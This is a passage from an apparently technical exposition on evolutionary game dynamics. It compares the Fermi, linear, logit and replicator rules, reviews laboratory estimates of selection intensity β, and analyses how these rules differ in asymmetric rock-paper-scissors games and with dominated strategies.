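When selection is weak, the strength w of the linear imitation rule can be converted to a Fermi intensity β. *Universality of weak selection* shows that, to second order in the intensity, a smooth copying rule affects a newcomer's chance of taking over only through the ratio 2g′(0)/g(0), where g(0) is the probability of copying an equal earner and g′(0) is the slope at that point. This ratio is β for the Fermi rule and 2w/Δπ_max for the linear rule, where Δπ_max is the largest payoff gap. In the running game, the linear rule at full strength (w =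 1) therefore corresponds to β = 0.67, which also makes the two equations move at the same speed near the rest point.

No value of β makes the Fermi rule match the one-sided linear rule, under which people copy only those who earn more. The linear rule's odds in favour of the better strategy are infinite, however small the payoff gap. Multiplying the gap by a coefficient changes how often people switch, but they still switch only to the better strategy. *Universality of weak selection* excludes such rules because they have no meaningful weak-selection limit.

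### Under the logit rule, temperature moves the rest point

The formula 1/(1 + exp(−βΔπ)) also appears in the logit rule, with a different meaning. A person who reconsiders under the logit rule chooses A with this probability, where Δπ is A's payoff minus B's, whatever they are using now and whether or not they have met anyone who uses A. The share of A then follows

dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔπ)) − x.

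The first term is the share of reconsidering people who choose A, and the second is the share who were using it.

In the running game, the two strategies earn the same when 25% of people use A. Under the logit rule, half of the people who reconsider then choose A. Only a quarter of them were using it before, so A's share rises. Under the Fermi rule, people consider switching only after meeting somebody who uses the other strategy, and they then switch with probability one half. Switches in the two directions cancel, so the share stays at 25%.

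Under logit choice, the population stops changing when the share playing A equals the probability of choosing A, which is 37.6% at β = 1. At that point A earns 1 and B earns 1.5, but enough people keep choosing A by mistake to offset B's higher payoff.

| β | Rest point, logit rule | Rest point, Fermi rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | every state |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 25% |
| 1 | 37.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 25% |
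| 10 | 27.4% | 25% |
| 100 | 25.3% | 25% |

The logit rule resembles the magnet more closely than the Fermi rule does. A logit population moves towards an even split as the temperature rises and approaches best response as it falls. LaCroix and Mohseni's statement about infinite intensity would be correct for the logit rule.

The two rules share a formula, so the formula alone may not show which one a paper uses. If some people still switch to B when everybody uses A, the paper isn't using the Fermi rule, and the rest points may depend on β.

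### What people do in the laboratory

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues made the largest direct measurement of β in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010). They divided 400 first-semester biology students at three German universities into 25 groups of 16. Each group was placed on a virtual 4 × 4 grid with wrapped edges, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students chose once whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with all four neighbours. Cooperating earned €0.30 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, while defecting earned €0.40 against a cooperator and €0.10 against a defector. After each round, students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 the computer reshuffled the positions every round.

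The estimates come from the 5,760 decisions in the groups with fixed neighbours. For every student with at least one neighbour who had made the other choice, Traulsen and colleagues calculated the payoff gap between the student and the most successful such neighbour, and recorded whether the student switched. Students switched more often when the gap was larger. Fitting the Fermi formula gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros and summed over four neighbours. Using the average payoff of the neighbours who had made the other choice, instead of the highest, gave almost the same estimate, 1.15 ± 0.23.

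The largest possible gap in this game is €1.60, between a defector with four cooperating neighbours and a cooperator with none. Multiplying by 1.20 gives 1.9, so even then the fitted curve has 13% of people staying with the worse choice. Traulsen and colleagues consider β high enough that results derived for weak selection may not apply. *Universality of weak selection*, written partly by the same researchers, cites the experiment as a sign that human updating has some features of weak selection. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the product is 1.9 at the largest gap but only 0.5 at a gap of €0.40.

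Imitation left much of the students' behaviour unexplained. When a student and all four neighbours defected, the student cooperated in the next round in 25% of 1,400 cases. When all five cooperated, the student defected in the next round in 28% of cases, though there were only 45. The Fermi rule predicts zero for both, because these students had no neighbour with a different strategy to copy.

A second analysis in the same paper compared decisions with the rule "copy your best-performing neighbour, or stay put if you did best". In the first rounds, 38% of decisions broke this rule, and that share fell by about 4% of its value each round, to 15% by the end. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) still cites the 38% as evidence that people do more than imitate, but the figure understates how often they choose without imitating. With two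 options, a random choice agrees with the rule half the time, so in the model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, people choose at random in 76% of decisions at the start and 30% at the end.

Cooperators and defectors also behaved differently. With separate curves for each, students whose neighbour had the same payoff switched with probability 0.53 if they were cooperating and 0.31 if they were defecting. The proof that the Fermi and replicator equations share their rest points assumed one copying curve for everybody, and with two curves the flows between strategies no longer balance when payoffs are equal. If payoffs in the running game were in euros, A-users were as reluctant to switch as the experiment's defectors, and B-users were as ready to switch as its cooperators, the population would rest at 39% A-users instead of 25%. The measured difference between cooperators and defectors would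 affect the outcome of a two-strategy model more than the choice between the linear and the Fermi formula.

#### Do people imitate success?

A fitted β above zero doesn't prove that people copy those who do better. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data from all 400 students to test three rules: copying the best neighbour with some random choices, the Fermi rule with random switching, and "moody conditional cooperation", in which people respond to how many neighbours cooperated and to their own previous choice, but ignore payoffs.

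About 75% of decisions matched the choice of the best-performing neighbour. But defectors nearly always earn the most in a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who defects for any reason appears to be imitating. To measure this effect, Grujić and colleagues kept each player's decisions but assigned each player random neighbours, repeating this 10,000 times. The real data contained slightly more apparent imitation than the shuffled data, and the difference was statistically significant.

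Students clearly followed the moody pattern. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, while those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had. The experiment found no more cooperation with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones. All the fitted rules predicted this, so the overall level of cooperation couldn't be used to tell them apart.

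An earlier experiment on a larger grid, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had the same problem. More than 70% of actions were consistent with imitating the best neighbour, yet simulations of that rule ended with no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, never the intermediate level that the players reached. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) goes further and concludes that people update by a rule that ignores relative payoffs. It limits this claim to humans in social dilemmas, since payoff differences drive reproduction in biology.

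In these experiments everyone could see their neighbours' payoffs. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, hid them from some players. The 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, played on the same kind of 4 × 4 grid for 50 rounds. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while four saw only the choices. Cooperating earned 5 points against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, and defecting earned 6 and 1 respectively. Each point was worth €0.02.

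Grujić and Lenaerts fitted an S-shaped curve to the probability of switching. The curve's slope for the payoff gap, which corresponds to β, was 0.026 per point when players couldn't see the neighbours' payoffs and 0.064 when they could. Grujić and Lenaerts take this highly significant increase as support for rules that compare payoffs, such as the Fermi rule, but add that players may have reacted emotionally to being behind, without meaning to copy anybody.

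Players who had no payoffs to compare still switched more often when the payoff gap was large, with a slope of 0.026, presumably because neighbours' choices affect both the gap and players' decisions to switch. About two fifths of the slope that an ordinary experiment would report as β therefore appears even without payoff comparison. In the same data, having cooperated in the previous round raised the probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each additional cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3 points.

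#### Learning from one's own payoffs

People could also learn from what their own choices have earned them, without looking at anyone else. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, describe a way to isolate this kind of learning. Participants put virtual coins into a "black box" that returns an uncertain number of coins. In the original version, they are playing a public goods game with one another but don't know it. Participants have nobody to imitate and no reason to be generous.

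In the earlier experiments, contributions began at around 40–50% of the coins and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth and last round, both in the black box and in an ordinary public goods game. In the 2022 study, Burton-Chellew and West replaced the hidden human partners with computers that contributed at random, and the rate of learning didn't change significantly. They also made the task harder by using groups of 12 or a higher return on each coin. In these harder versions, participants were still contributing nearly half of their 20 coins at the end of 16 rounds, but only 5 or 6 coins at the end of 40.

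Cooperation can therefore decline without imitation, although an imitation model would also predict the decline. The black box provides less evidence about games in which people can see one another's payoffs, because its design hides them. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) also supports individual learning. It compares imitative and non-imitative rules with laboratory data and finds that reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked well for them, reproduces human behaviour best.

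Pure payoff-seeking doesn't always explain people's behaviour either. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) reanalyses an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against computer programs. Cooperating in every round would have earned them the most against every program. They learned to cooperate with generous programs, reaching 85% cooperation in the last three rounds. But selfish learning failed to explain their behaviour when earning more conflicted with fairness.

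For a modeller the distinction matters even with two strategies. Learning from one's own payoffs can use the Fermi formula too. Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, use "introspection dynamics", in which a player compares their current payoff with what a randomly drawn alternative would have earned, and is more likely to switch the better the alternative looks. Suppose a player does this in the running game with the Fermi probability g. The only alternative to B is A, so B-users switch at rate g(Δπ) and A-users at rate g(−Δπ), whether or not anyone else uses the other strategy. Because g(Δπ) and g(−Δπ) add up to 1, the equation becomes

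dx/dt = (1 − x)g(Δπ) − x g(−Δπ) = g(Δπ) − x.

This is the logit equation, and its rest point is 37.6% for β = 1. Two models with the same formula and the same β can therefore settle at different states, because people in one compare themselves with others, while people in the other compare their own options.

Introspection hasn't reliably predicted behaviour so far. In Rossetti and colleagues' baseline model, pairs who play two games at once cooperate more than pairs who play only one. But in their experiment with 316 students, pairs who played both games cooperated 60.5% of the time in the game with the higher benefit, compared with 78.6% for pairs who played only that game.

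#### Straight line or S-curve?

The data so far can't reliably tell the straight-line response of the linear rule from the S-curve of the Fermi rule.

In the 2010 experiment, the best-fitting straight line that passes through 50% at equal payoffs stays within 2.5 percentage points of the fitted Fermi curve for payoff differences from −€1.60 to €1.60. The game allows only 14 different comparisons between a student and the best neighbour with the other choice, so there are about 300 decisions per comparison on average. The sampling error on each point is between 2 and 3 percentage points, about as large as the greatest difference between the line and the curve. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same students made many of the decisions.

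The design also limited a cooperator's gap to the best defecting neighbour to between −€0.20 and €1.60, and a defector's gap to the best cooperating neighbour to between −€1.60 and €0.20. The upper half of the curve therefore describes cooperators and the lower half defectors, and the two groups differ in how readily they switch at any given gap. A bend in the combined data could come from this difference or from the shape of the response.

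The 2020 experiment has the same limitation at the upper end. For players who could see payoffs, the fitted probability of switching rises from 29% at a gap of zero to 66% at the largest gap of 24 points, and an S-curve is nearly straight over that range. An experiment would need bigger gaps to distinguish the Fermi curve from a straight line. If the stakes in the 2010 game doubled and β per euro stayed the same, the largest difference between the best-fitting straight line and the Fermi curve would be 9 to 10 percentage points. Games in which each strategy sometimes earns more than the other, such as the snowdrift game, would also separate players' response to the gap from their reluctance to leave a particular strategy.

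### Choosing and reporting β

The product of β and the largest payoff gap the game allows is the quantity to compare across models, because it has no units and doesn't depend on whether payoffs are summed or averaged.

| Source | Reported value | How payoffs enter | β × largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, 2006, prisoner's dilemma with 20 players | 0.01 | summed over 19 partners | 0.21 |
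| LaCroix and Mohseni | 5 | averaged, with an endowment of 1 | at most 5 |
| Traulsen and colleagues, 2010 experiment | 1.20 per euro | summed over 4 neighbours | 1.9 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, payoffs visible | 0.064 per point | summed over 4 neighbours | 1.5 |

The two laboratory estimates of β are 1.2 and 3.2 per euro, but multiplied by the largest payoff gap in each experiment they become 1.9 and 1.5. Two experiments with similar games and similar participants are weak evidence for a constant of human behaviour, but a product between 1.5 and 2 is a reasonable starting point for a model of people who can see one another's payoffs. In the running game, where the largest gap is 3, this gives a β between 0.5 and 0.65. At a product of 1.9, the replicator equation with speed β/2 is 29% too fast at the largest gap and more accurate at smaller gaps.

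A model that takes β from the 2010 experiment should also include random switching. In that experiment, 25% of people switched when they had nobody to copy, and this was a larger part of the measured behaviour than the payoff-based copying that β describes.

If the Fermi rule is meant to approximate the replicator equation, the product should stay below the earlier threshold of 0.35. For studying strong selection, the value matters less than the reason for choosing an imitative rule, because in the limit an imitative rule becomes "copy anyone who does better", while a direct rule leads to best response. *Evolving Rules* (2025) describes a 2002 model of coordination games in which the long-run outcome depended on how many players imitated and how many chose best responses.

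When no measurement applies, it is better to run several selection intensities than to defend one. Setting the product of intensity and payoff difference to 0.1, 1 and 10 covers nearly linear copying, an intermediate case and something close to a step function. *Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game* (2022) runs a logit model with the noise parameter set to 0.001, 0.05 and 300, then compares the results with laboratory play. If a conclusion changes between values, a study should report the value at which it changes. Roca and colleagues stress that details of the update rule can change results qualitatively, which is a reason to justify the rule and its intensity from the system being studied.

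To reproduce a result, a reader needs to know the payoff matrix and its units, whether players sum or average their payoffs and over how many partners, and whether the reported number is β or its inverse. In Szabó and Tőke's notation, K = 0.1 means β = 10. The paper should also state whose payoff enters the comparison. The original rule uses a random role model, while both analyses of the 400 students used the best neighbour who had made the other choice. A β estimated under one rule may not be right for a simulation that uses the other.

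## Comparing the rules with three or more strategies

With two strategies, the population state moves along a line, so two equations that always move it in the same direction lead to the same place. With three strategies, the state is a point in a triangle whose corners are the states where everyone uses the same strategy. Paths can curve and circle inside the triangle, and the Fermi and replicator equations can move the population in different directions from the same state.

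Adding up the flows between every pair of strategies gives the Fermi equation for any number of strategies:

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j tanh(β(π_i − π_j)/2).

In the replicator equation, a strategy's growth rate depends only on the difference between its payoff and the population average. In the Fermi equation, it depends separately on the payoff gap between that strategy and each of the others, and tanh compresses large gaps more than small ones.

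A lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors makes the difference visible. Ties pay 0 and every loss costs 1, but the three wins are worth different amounts:

| Your strategy | Other plays rock | Other plays paper | Other plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Paper | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose 50% of people play rock, 15% paper and 35% scissors. Rock then earns 0.06 on average, paper 1.65 and scissors −0.43, and the population's average is 0.13. Rock earns less than the average, so its share falls at a per-head rate of 0.069 under the replicator equation. Under the Fermi equation with β = 2, rock's share rises at a per-head rate of 0.020. Paper's much higher payoff raises the population's average, but under the Fermi rule a rock player compares payoffs with a paper player only 15% of the time, and with a scissors player, who earns less, 35% of the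 time.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes the extreme case in which people always copy anyone who does better, which is the Fermi rule at infinite β. A strategy then spreads if its payoff is above the median, rather than above the mean as under the replicator equation.

### Rest points and local stability

Despite these disagreements about direction, the two equations have the same rest points for any β above 0. The replicator equation is at rest exactly when all the strategies in use earn the same. In that case every term in the Fermi equation is zero, so it is at rest too. Conversely, at a rest point of the Fermi equation, the terms for the best-paid strategy in use must sum to zero. None of them is negative, because no strategy in use earns more, so every term is zero and all the strategies in use earn the same.

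The lopsided game has four rest points. Three are the corners, and the fourth is an interior state with about 14% rock, 31% paper and 55% scissors, where everyone earns 0.016.

Near an interior rest point, where every strategy has users, all the payoff gaps are small, so the small-gap approximation from the two-strategy case applies. A strategy's per-head growth rate under the Fermi equation is approximately

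Σ_j x_j β(π_i − π_j)/2 = (β/2)(π_i − π_avg).

The linearised Fermi equations, which keep only the terms proportional to the deviation from the rest point, are β/2 times those of the replicator equation. Stability normally depends on the eigenvalues of these equations, which give the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink. The factor β/2 changes how fast deviations grow or shrink but not the signs of the eigenvalues.

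In the lopsided game, a small deviation from the interior rest point circles it once every 11.3 units of time under the replicator equation and shrinks by about 8.5% per loop. Under the Fermi equation, each loop takes 2/β times as long, but the deviation shrinks by the same percentage.

At other rest points, some strategies are absent and might invade. Suppose everyone present earns π*, and a few people start to use an absent strategy i. Their payoff differs by π_i − π* from that of everyone they meet, so their per-head growth rate is tanh(β(π_i − π*)/2) under the Fermi equation and π_i − π* under the replicator equation. These rates have the same sign, so a strategy that can invade under one equation can invade under the other.

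The two rules therefore agree on local stability for every β above 0, except in borderline cases where the linearised equations don't determine stability because a deviation neither grows nor shrinks at first order. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a more general result by Ross Cressman for imitation rules under which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster. At a rest point where some strategies are absent, though, no single factor converts the replicator's rates into the Fermi rates. When everyone in the lopsided game plays rock, paper invades at a rate of 4 under the replicator equation and 1.0 under the Fermi equation with β = 2. When everyone plays paper, scissors invades at 0.50 and 0.46. Compressing the larger rate doesn't change stability at any one corner, but it matters when the population moves from corner to corner.

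### Rock-paper-scissors under the replicator equation

Christopher Zeeman worked out the replicator's behaviour in rock-paper-scissors in 1980, and Hofbauer and Sigmund state his theorem in terms of the determinant of the payoff matrix. With ties set to 0, the determinant is the product of the three wins minus the product of the sizes of the three losses. If it is positive, every population that starts with all three strategies in use spirals in to the interior rest point. If it is negative, every such population that doesn't start at the rest point spirals out towards the boundary cycle, in which nearly everyone plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and so on. If it is zero, the population repeats a closed loop that depends on where it started.

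For the lopsided game, the determinant is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. Because this is positive, the population converges to the interior rest point from any starting mix that includes every strategy.

Under the replicator equation, three-strategy games have no limit cycles, which are isolated loops that nearby paths approach or leave. This is why Zeeman's theorem can use one number to determine long-run behavior across the whole triangle. With four strategies, the replicator equation can itself produce periodic and chaotic attractors.

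### How the Fermi equation can make the boundary cycle attract

The boundary cycle attracts if the rare strategies become rarer on each trip round it. Suppose nearly everyone plays rock, and paper has a tiny share ε. Paper grows at a per-head rate e, while scissors, which loses to rock, shrinks at a rate c. Paper takes over after a time of about ln(1/ε)/e, by which point the share of scissors, the next invader, has fallen to about ε^(c/e). Each corner therefore raises the invader's starting share to the power c/e, and a full loop raises it to the product of the three c/e ratios. If that product is above 1, the invader starts from a smaller share on each loop and the population gets closer to the boundary cycle.

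Yang, Rogers and Dawes (2017), in *Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance*, use this corner-by-corner method to estimate how long a loop takes in a model with mutation. Without mutation, the method gives a simple test. Under the replicator equation the growth rates are the wins and the shrinking rates are the losses, so the boundary cycle attracts when the product of the losses exceeds the product of the wins, in agreement with Zeeman. Under the Fermi equation it attracts when

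the product of tanh(β·loss/2) exceeds the product of tanh(β·win/2).

In the table, the loop power is the first product divided by the second. The third column tracks an invader that starts with a share of one in a million. It leaves out the constant factors that arise between corners, which matter little when shares are this small.

| Equation, lopsided game | Loop power | Invader's share one loop later | Boundary cycle |
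|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0.83 | 1 in 100,000 | repels |
| Fermi, β = 0.1 | 0.84 | 1 in 110,000 | repels |
| Fermi, β = 0.44 | 1.00 | 1 in a million | borderline |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 1.43 | 1 in 410 million | attracts |
| Fermi, β = 2 | 1.78 | 1 in 49 billion | attracts |
| Fermi, β = 10 | 1.02 | 1 in 1.3 million | attracts |

Under the Fermi equation, the lopsided game's interior rest point is stable at every β, and above β ≈ 0.44 the boundary cycle is attracting too. At least one closed loop must then lie between them and divide the triangle. Populations that start close enough to the rest point settle at the mixture, while those that start close enough to the edge end up with one strategy nearly extinct, then another, for longer each time. Under the replicator equation, both kinds of population settle at the mixture.

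The win of 4 causes this. Under the replicator equation, paper takes over from rock four times as fast as it would with a win of 1, so scissors has little time to decline. Under the Fermi equation with β = 2, a win of 4 gives a growth rate of 1.0 and a win of 1 gives 0.76, so the large win does little to offset the two small ones. At very high β all six rates approach 1, so the loop power falls back towards 1.

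The largest payoff gap in this game is 5, between paper and scissors when everyone plays rock. At the threshold, β times this gap is about 2.2, slightly above the laboratory estimates of 1.5 and 1.9. A game with more unequal wins could have a lower threshold, so the laboratory range doesn't rule out the effect.

Simulations that start with roughly equal shares can easily miss the second attractor, because they may all settle at the mixture under either equation. To test whether the boundary cycle attracts, a modeller should also start runs near the edges, with one strategy below 1%, and track the logarithms of the shares so that tiny values don't get rounded to zero.

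### Turning the game round gives a limit cycle

Multiplying every payoff by −1 exchanges wins and losses. Rock now beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. Each win is worth 1, and the losses are 4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both equations run backwards, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Under the replicator equation, the population now spirals out from the interior rest point to the boundary cycle. Under the Fermi equation with β above 0.44, both the rest point and the boundary cycle repel the population, so it must approach a closed loop between them, and the game has at least one stable limit cycle. All three strategies keep rising and falling, and none comes close to dying out. The two equations therefore make opposite predictions about whether the strategies can coexist.

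These results are calculations for one game and do not determine how many loops there are or where they lie, which takes numerical work. The function ln tanh(z) is concave in ln z, so of all sets of three payoffs with the same product, three equal payoffs have the largest product of tanh values. Unequal wins therefore make the boundary cycle more attractive under the Fermi equation than under the replicator equation, and unequal losses make it less attractive.

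In a rock-paper-scissors game with wins of 4, 0.5 and 0.5 and losses of 1, the determinant is zero and the replicator equation gives closed loops everywhere. But under the Fermi equation, the boundary cycle attracts at every finite β above 0, because the product of the wins equals the product of the losses, and the losses are all equal while the wins are not.

### Why most studies don't show the difference

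Many studies of rock-paper-scissors use a symmetric game in which a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −s. In that game the Fermi test compares tanh(βs/2)³ with tanh(β/2)³, so for every β the boundary cycle attracts when s is above 1 and repels when s is below 1. The replicator equation has the same threshold.

*Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2007) compares several update rules, including the Fermi and linear rules, mainly in this game. *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (Schütt and Claussen, 2010) states that the Fermi process leads to a nonlinear replicator equation "with similar properties". That is a fair description of the symmetric game studied there, but not of games with unequal wins or losses.

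The mathematical literature has a similar gap. *Evolutionary Games and Imitation Dynamics* (Rieder 2009), a thesis, analyses rules in which the response to a payoff difference is that difference raised to a power α, with its sign kept. It shows that when people copy anyone who does better, the symmetric game has the same three outcomes as under the replicator equation, but it leaves the general asymmetric game open. Studying power rules wouldn't have revealed the effect at the boundary anyway. Raising all six payoffs to the same power doesn't change which product is larger, so the boundary test gives the same answer as under the replicator equation for every α above 0.

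The closest published counterparts to the lopsided game use a different family of imitation rules, in which a strategy's growth rate is a function f of its own payoff, minus the population's average of f. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) explains a construction by Hofbauer and Weibull that compares such a rule with the replicator equation in rock-paper-scissors. Solutions of the replicator equation spiral inward if the tie payoff is below the average of the win and loss payoffs. Under the other rule, solutions near the boundary spiral outward if f(tie) is above the average of f(win) and f(loss).

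Suppose f is the square root and the payoffs are 1 for a tie, 1.96 for a win and 0.25 for a loss. The win and loss payoffs average 1.105, so the replicator equation spirals inward. Their square roots average 0.95, so under the square-root rule the boundary cycle attracts, while the centre stays stable. In this family, the rules can behave differently even in a symmetric game, because f treats gains and losses differently. Viossat also constructs the opposite case, in which the centre and the boundary both repel, with a limit cycle or a band of closed loops between them.

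Two studies in other settings support the general point. Hofbauer and Schlag (2000), in *Sophisticated Imitation in Cyclic Games*, study two populations that play a game such as matching pennies and update in discrete steps. The equilibrium is unstable, but when people observe more than one other person's outcome, some imitation rule keeps play cycling close to it. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* couples two strategies to a changing environment and finds that the imitation function can change the global dynamics but not the local stability of the interior rest point.

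### Zero-sum games keep their closed loops

In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1. Under the linearised equations, small deviations from equilibrium circle it without growing or shrinking. The cubic terms that tanh adds could in principle change this, but they don't.

Rock's payoff minus paper's turns out to depend only on the share of scissors, and equals 3x_S − 1. The other two gaps have the same form. Dividing the Fermi equation by x_R x_P x_S, which changes only the speed, gives

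dx_R/dt = h(x_S) − h(x_P), where h(x) = tanh(β(3x − 1)/2)/x,

and the equations for paper and scissors follow by rotating the letters. Now let H be a function whose slope is h, and add up H(x_R) + H(x_P) + H(x_S). The rate of change of this sum is

h(x_R)[h(x_S) − h(x_P)] + h(x_P)[h(x_R) − h(x_S)] + h(x_S)[h(x_P) − h(x_R)],

in which every product appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum therefore never changes, and the population follows a closed loop around the state of equal shares. For the replicator equation, the same steps with 3x − 1 in place of the tanh show that the product x_R x_P x_S stays constant.

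Rieder proves that every zero-sum rock-paper-scissors game has only closed loops under the power rules. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that three-strategy zero-sum games have a conserved quantity under any imitation rule whose response to payoff gaps is increasing and symmetric. Whether this also holds for more than three strategies was an open problem when they wrote.

The loops have slightly different shapes under the two rules. If a population starts with 80% rock and 10% each of paper and scissors, rock falls to 3.4% under the replicator equation and to 2.7% in the limit of infinite β. Traulsen and Hauert warn that even the replicator equation needs a carefully chosen numerical method, because a crude one gradually moves from one loop to another. Random drift moves a finite population outward even without numerical error.

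### Strategies that are always worse

A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy, or a mixture of several, earns more in every population state.

Both equations eliminate a strategy that a single other strategy dominates. Suppose strategy k always earns more than strategy i. Because tanh is an increasing function, each term in k's sum, tanh(β(π_k − π_j)/2), is larger than the corresponding term in i's. The per-head growth rate of k therefore always exceeds that of i by at least some fixed amount, so the ratio x_i/x_k shrinks to zero. Once i is gone, any strategy that another remaining strategy dominates is eliminated too.

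Domination by a mixture is harder to analyze. Suppose a mixture that uses each strategy k with weight q_k strictly dominates strategy i. Under the replicator equation, Σ_k q_k ln x_k − ln x_i grows at a rate equal to the mixture's payoff minus the payoff of i. This difference stays above a positive constant, so the quantity rises without limit, which is possible only if x_i falls to zero.

Under the Fermi equation, the rate of growth is instead the average growth rate of the strategies in the mixture minus the growth rate of i, and this can be negative. Suppose that in some state strategy T earns 10, B earns 0 and M earns 4.9. An even mixture of T and B earns 5, more than M. Let β = 2. If nearly everyone uses B, then T grows at a rate of 1, B at 0 and M at almost exactly 1, because the curve has levelled off. The average for T and B is 0.5, so the dominated strategy M grows faster than the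 mixture. If nearly everyone uses T, then T grows at 0 while B and M both shrink at a rate of about 1, so M does worse than the mixture. Because the curve is S-shaped, strategies with middling payoffs do better relative to the mixture when most people earn little than when most people earn a lot.

In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) prove that convex monotonic imitation rules eliminate every strictly dominated pure strategy. A rule is convex monotonic if, whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the strategies in the mixture also have a higher average growth rate than the pure strategy. Hofbauer and Weibull also prove that if a rule lacks this property, a dominated strategy can survive in some games.

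The example with T, M and B shows that the Fermi equation lacks the property, so the guarantee of elimination doesn't apply to it. The converse doesn't directly apply either, because it covers rules in which a strategy's growth rate is a function of its own payoff, whereas a Fermi growth rate also depends on the other strategies' payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a 1995 result of Hofbauer's on rules based on payoff differences, which shows that strictly dominated strategies can survive under essentially all nonlinear responses. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, calls it surprising that they can survive when players copy anyone who does better.

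#### A dominated strategy that survives

Adding a fourth strategy to the lopsided game, as in Hofbauer and Weibull's construction, gives a concrete case. The fourth strategy is to sit out, which earns 0.01 against rock, paper or scissors and 0 against another person who sits out. Rock, paper and scissors each earn 0.01 against someone who sits out.

A mixture of 27% rock, 15% paper and 58% scissors dominates sitting out. It earns 0.02 against rock, 0.02 against paper, 0.012 against scissors and 0.01 against sitting out. Under the replicator equation, sitting out therefore disappears from every population that starts with all four strategies.

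Under the Fermi equation, when everyone plays rock or sits out, the two strategies earn the same if half the population uses each, and that mixture is stable until paper is introduced. The same holds for paper until scissors is introduced, and for scissors until rock is introduced. The new boundary cycle connects these three half-and-half states instead of the three corners. Only half the population plays the game in each state, so the payoff gaps that drive the cycle are half as large as before. The test for whether the cycle attracts is the same with β/2 in place of β, so the new cycle attracts when β is above about 0.88.

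With β = 2, a population that starts close enough to this cycle stays near it. Sitting out loses users each time a new strategy sweeps in, then recovers to half the population before the next sweep, and the time between sweeps keeps growing. Sitting out therefore never dies out, even though the mixture earns a higher payoff against every opponent.

Because β and the payoffs enter the Fermi equation only as a product, rescaling the payoffs turns this into an example for any β above 0. For a particular game, on the other hand, a small enough β guarantees elimination. Let ε be the smallest lead that the mixture has in any state, and M the largest payoff gap in any state. The error in replacing tanh(z) by z is at most z³/3, and applying this bound to both growth rates shows that the Fermi equation eliminates the dominated strategy if

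(βM)² < 6ε/M.

If the mixture's payoff exceeds the dominated strategy's by at least a tenth of the largest payoff gap, βM below 0.77 is enough to ensure that the dominated strategy disappears. It may well disappear at higher β too, but a modeller has to check that by simulation.

### Looking at more than one person

The comparison so far assumes that people look at one random role model. If they meet several people before choosing a strategy, a worse strategy can survive, as in the two-strategy examples of Mertikopoulos and Viossat described earlier.

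Their main theorem covers payoff-comparing rules under which the population can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. Dominated strategies can still survive in some games under these rules if three conditions hold. First, behaviour must change smoothly with payoffs and with the strategies' population shares. Second, except at a Nash equilibrium, some strategy in use must be losing users or gaining imitators. Third, when two strategies always earn the same payoff, the rarer one's per-capita growth rate must never be lower than the other's and must sometimes be higher. The result also holds if the more common strategy has the corresponding advantage instead.

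If a population settles down under such rules, it must settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no one uses a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy can therefore survive only in a game where the population keeps cycling. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove their result with a specially built game, then simulate a more familiar one, rock-paper-scissors with a "feeble twin" of scissors that always earns slightly less than scissors.

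A strategy that always earns less can survive more easily under the Fermi formula than under the rules in that theorem, because people who use the formula keep switching even when payoffs are equal. Suppose there are two strategies, and each person meets three others, lists the different strategies they use, picks one from the list at random and then applies the Fermi probability. A strategy with a 10% share is then picked 13.6% of the time. If one strategy always earns less, with βΔπ = 0.1 between them, it settles at about 40% of the population. It dies out only when βΔπ is above 0.41. With a single random role model, it would die out at any β above 0.

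An advantage for common strategies has the opposite effect on cycling. If people consider only the strategy that most of the three others use, they consider a strategy with a 10% share just 2.8% of the time, and they hardly ever consider an invader with a tiny share. Corners that rare strategies could otherwise invade then become stable. *Social learning with complex contagion* (2024) reports this kind of change in a related model. At one parameter setting the model is the replicator equation and rock-paper-scissors cycles, but at higher settings the population is drawn to the corners.

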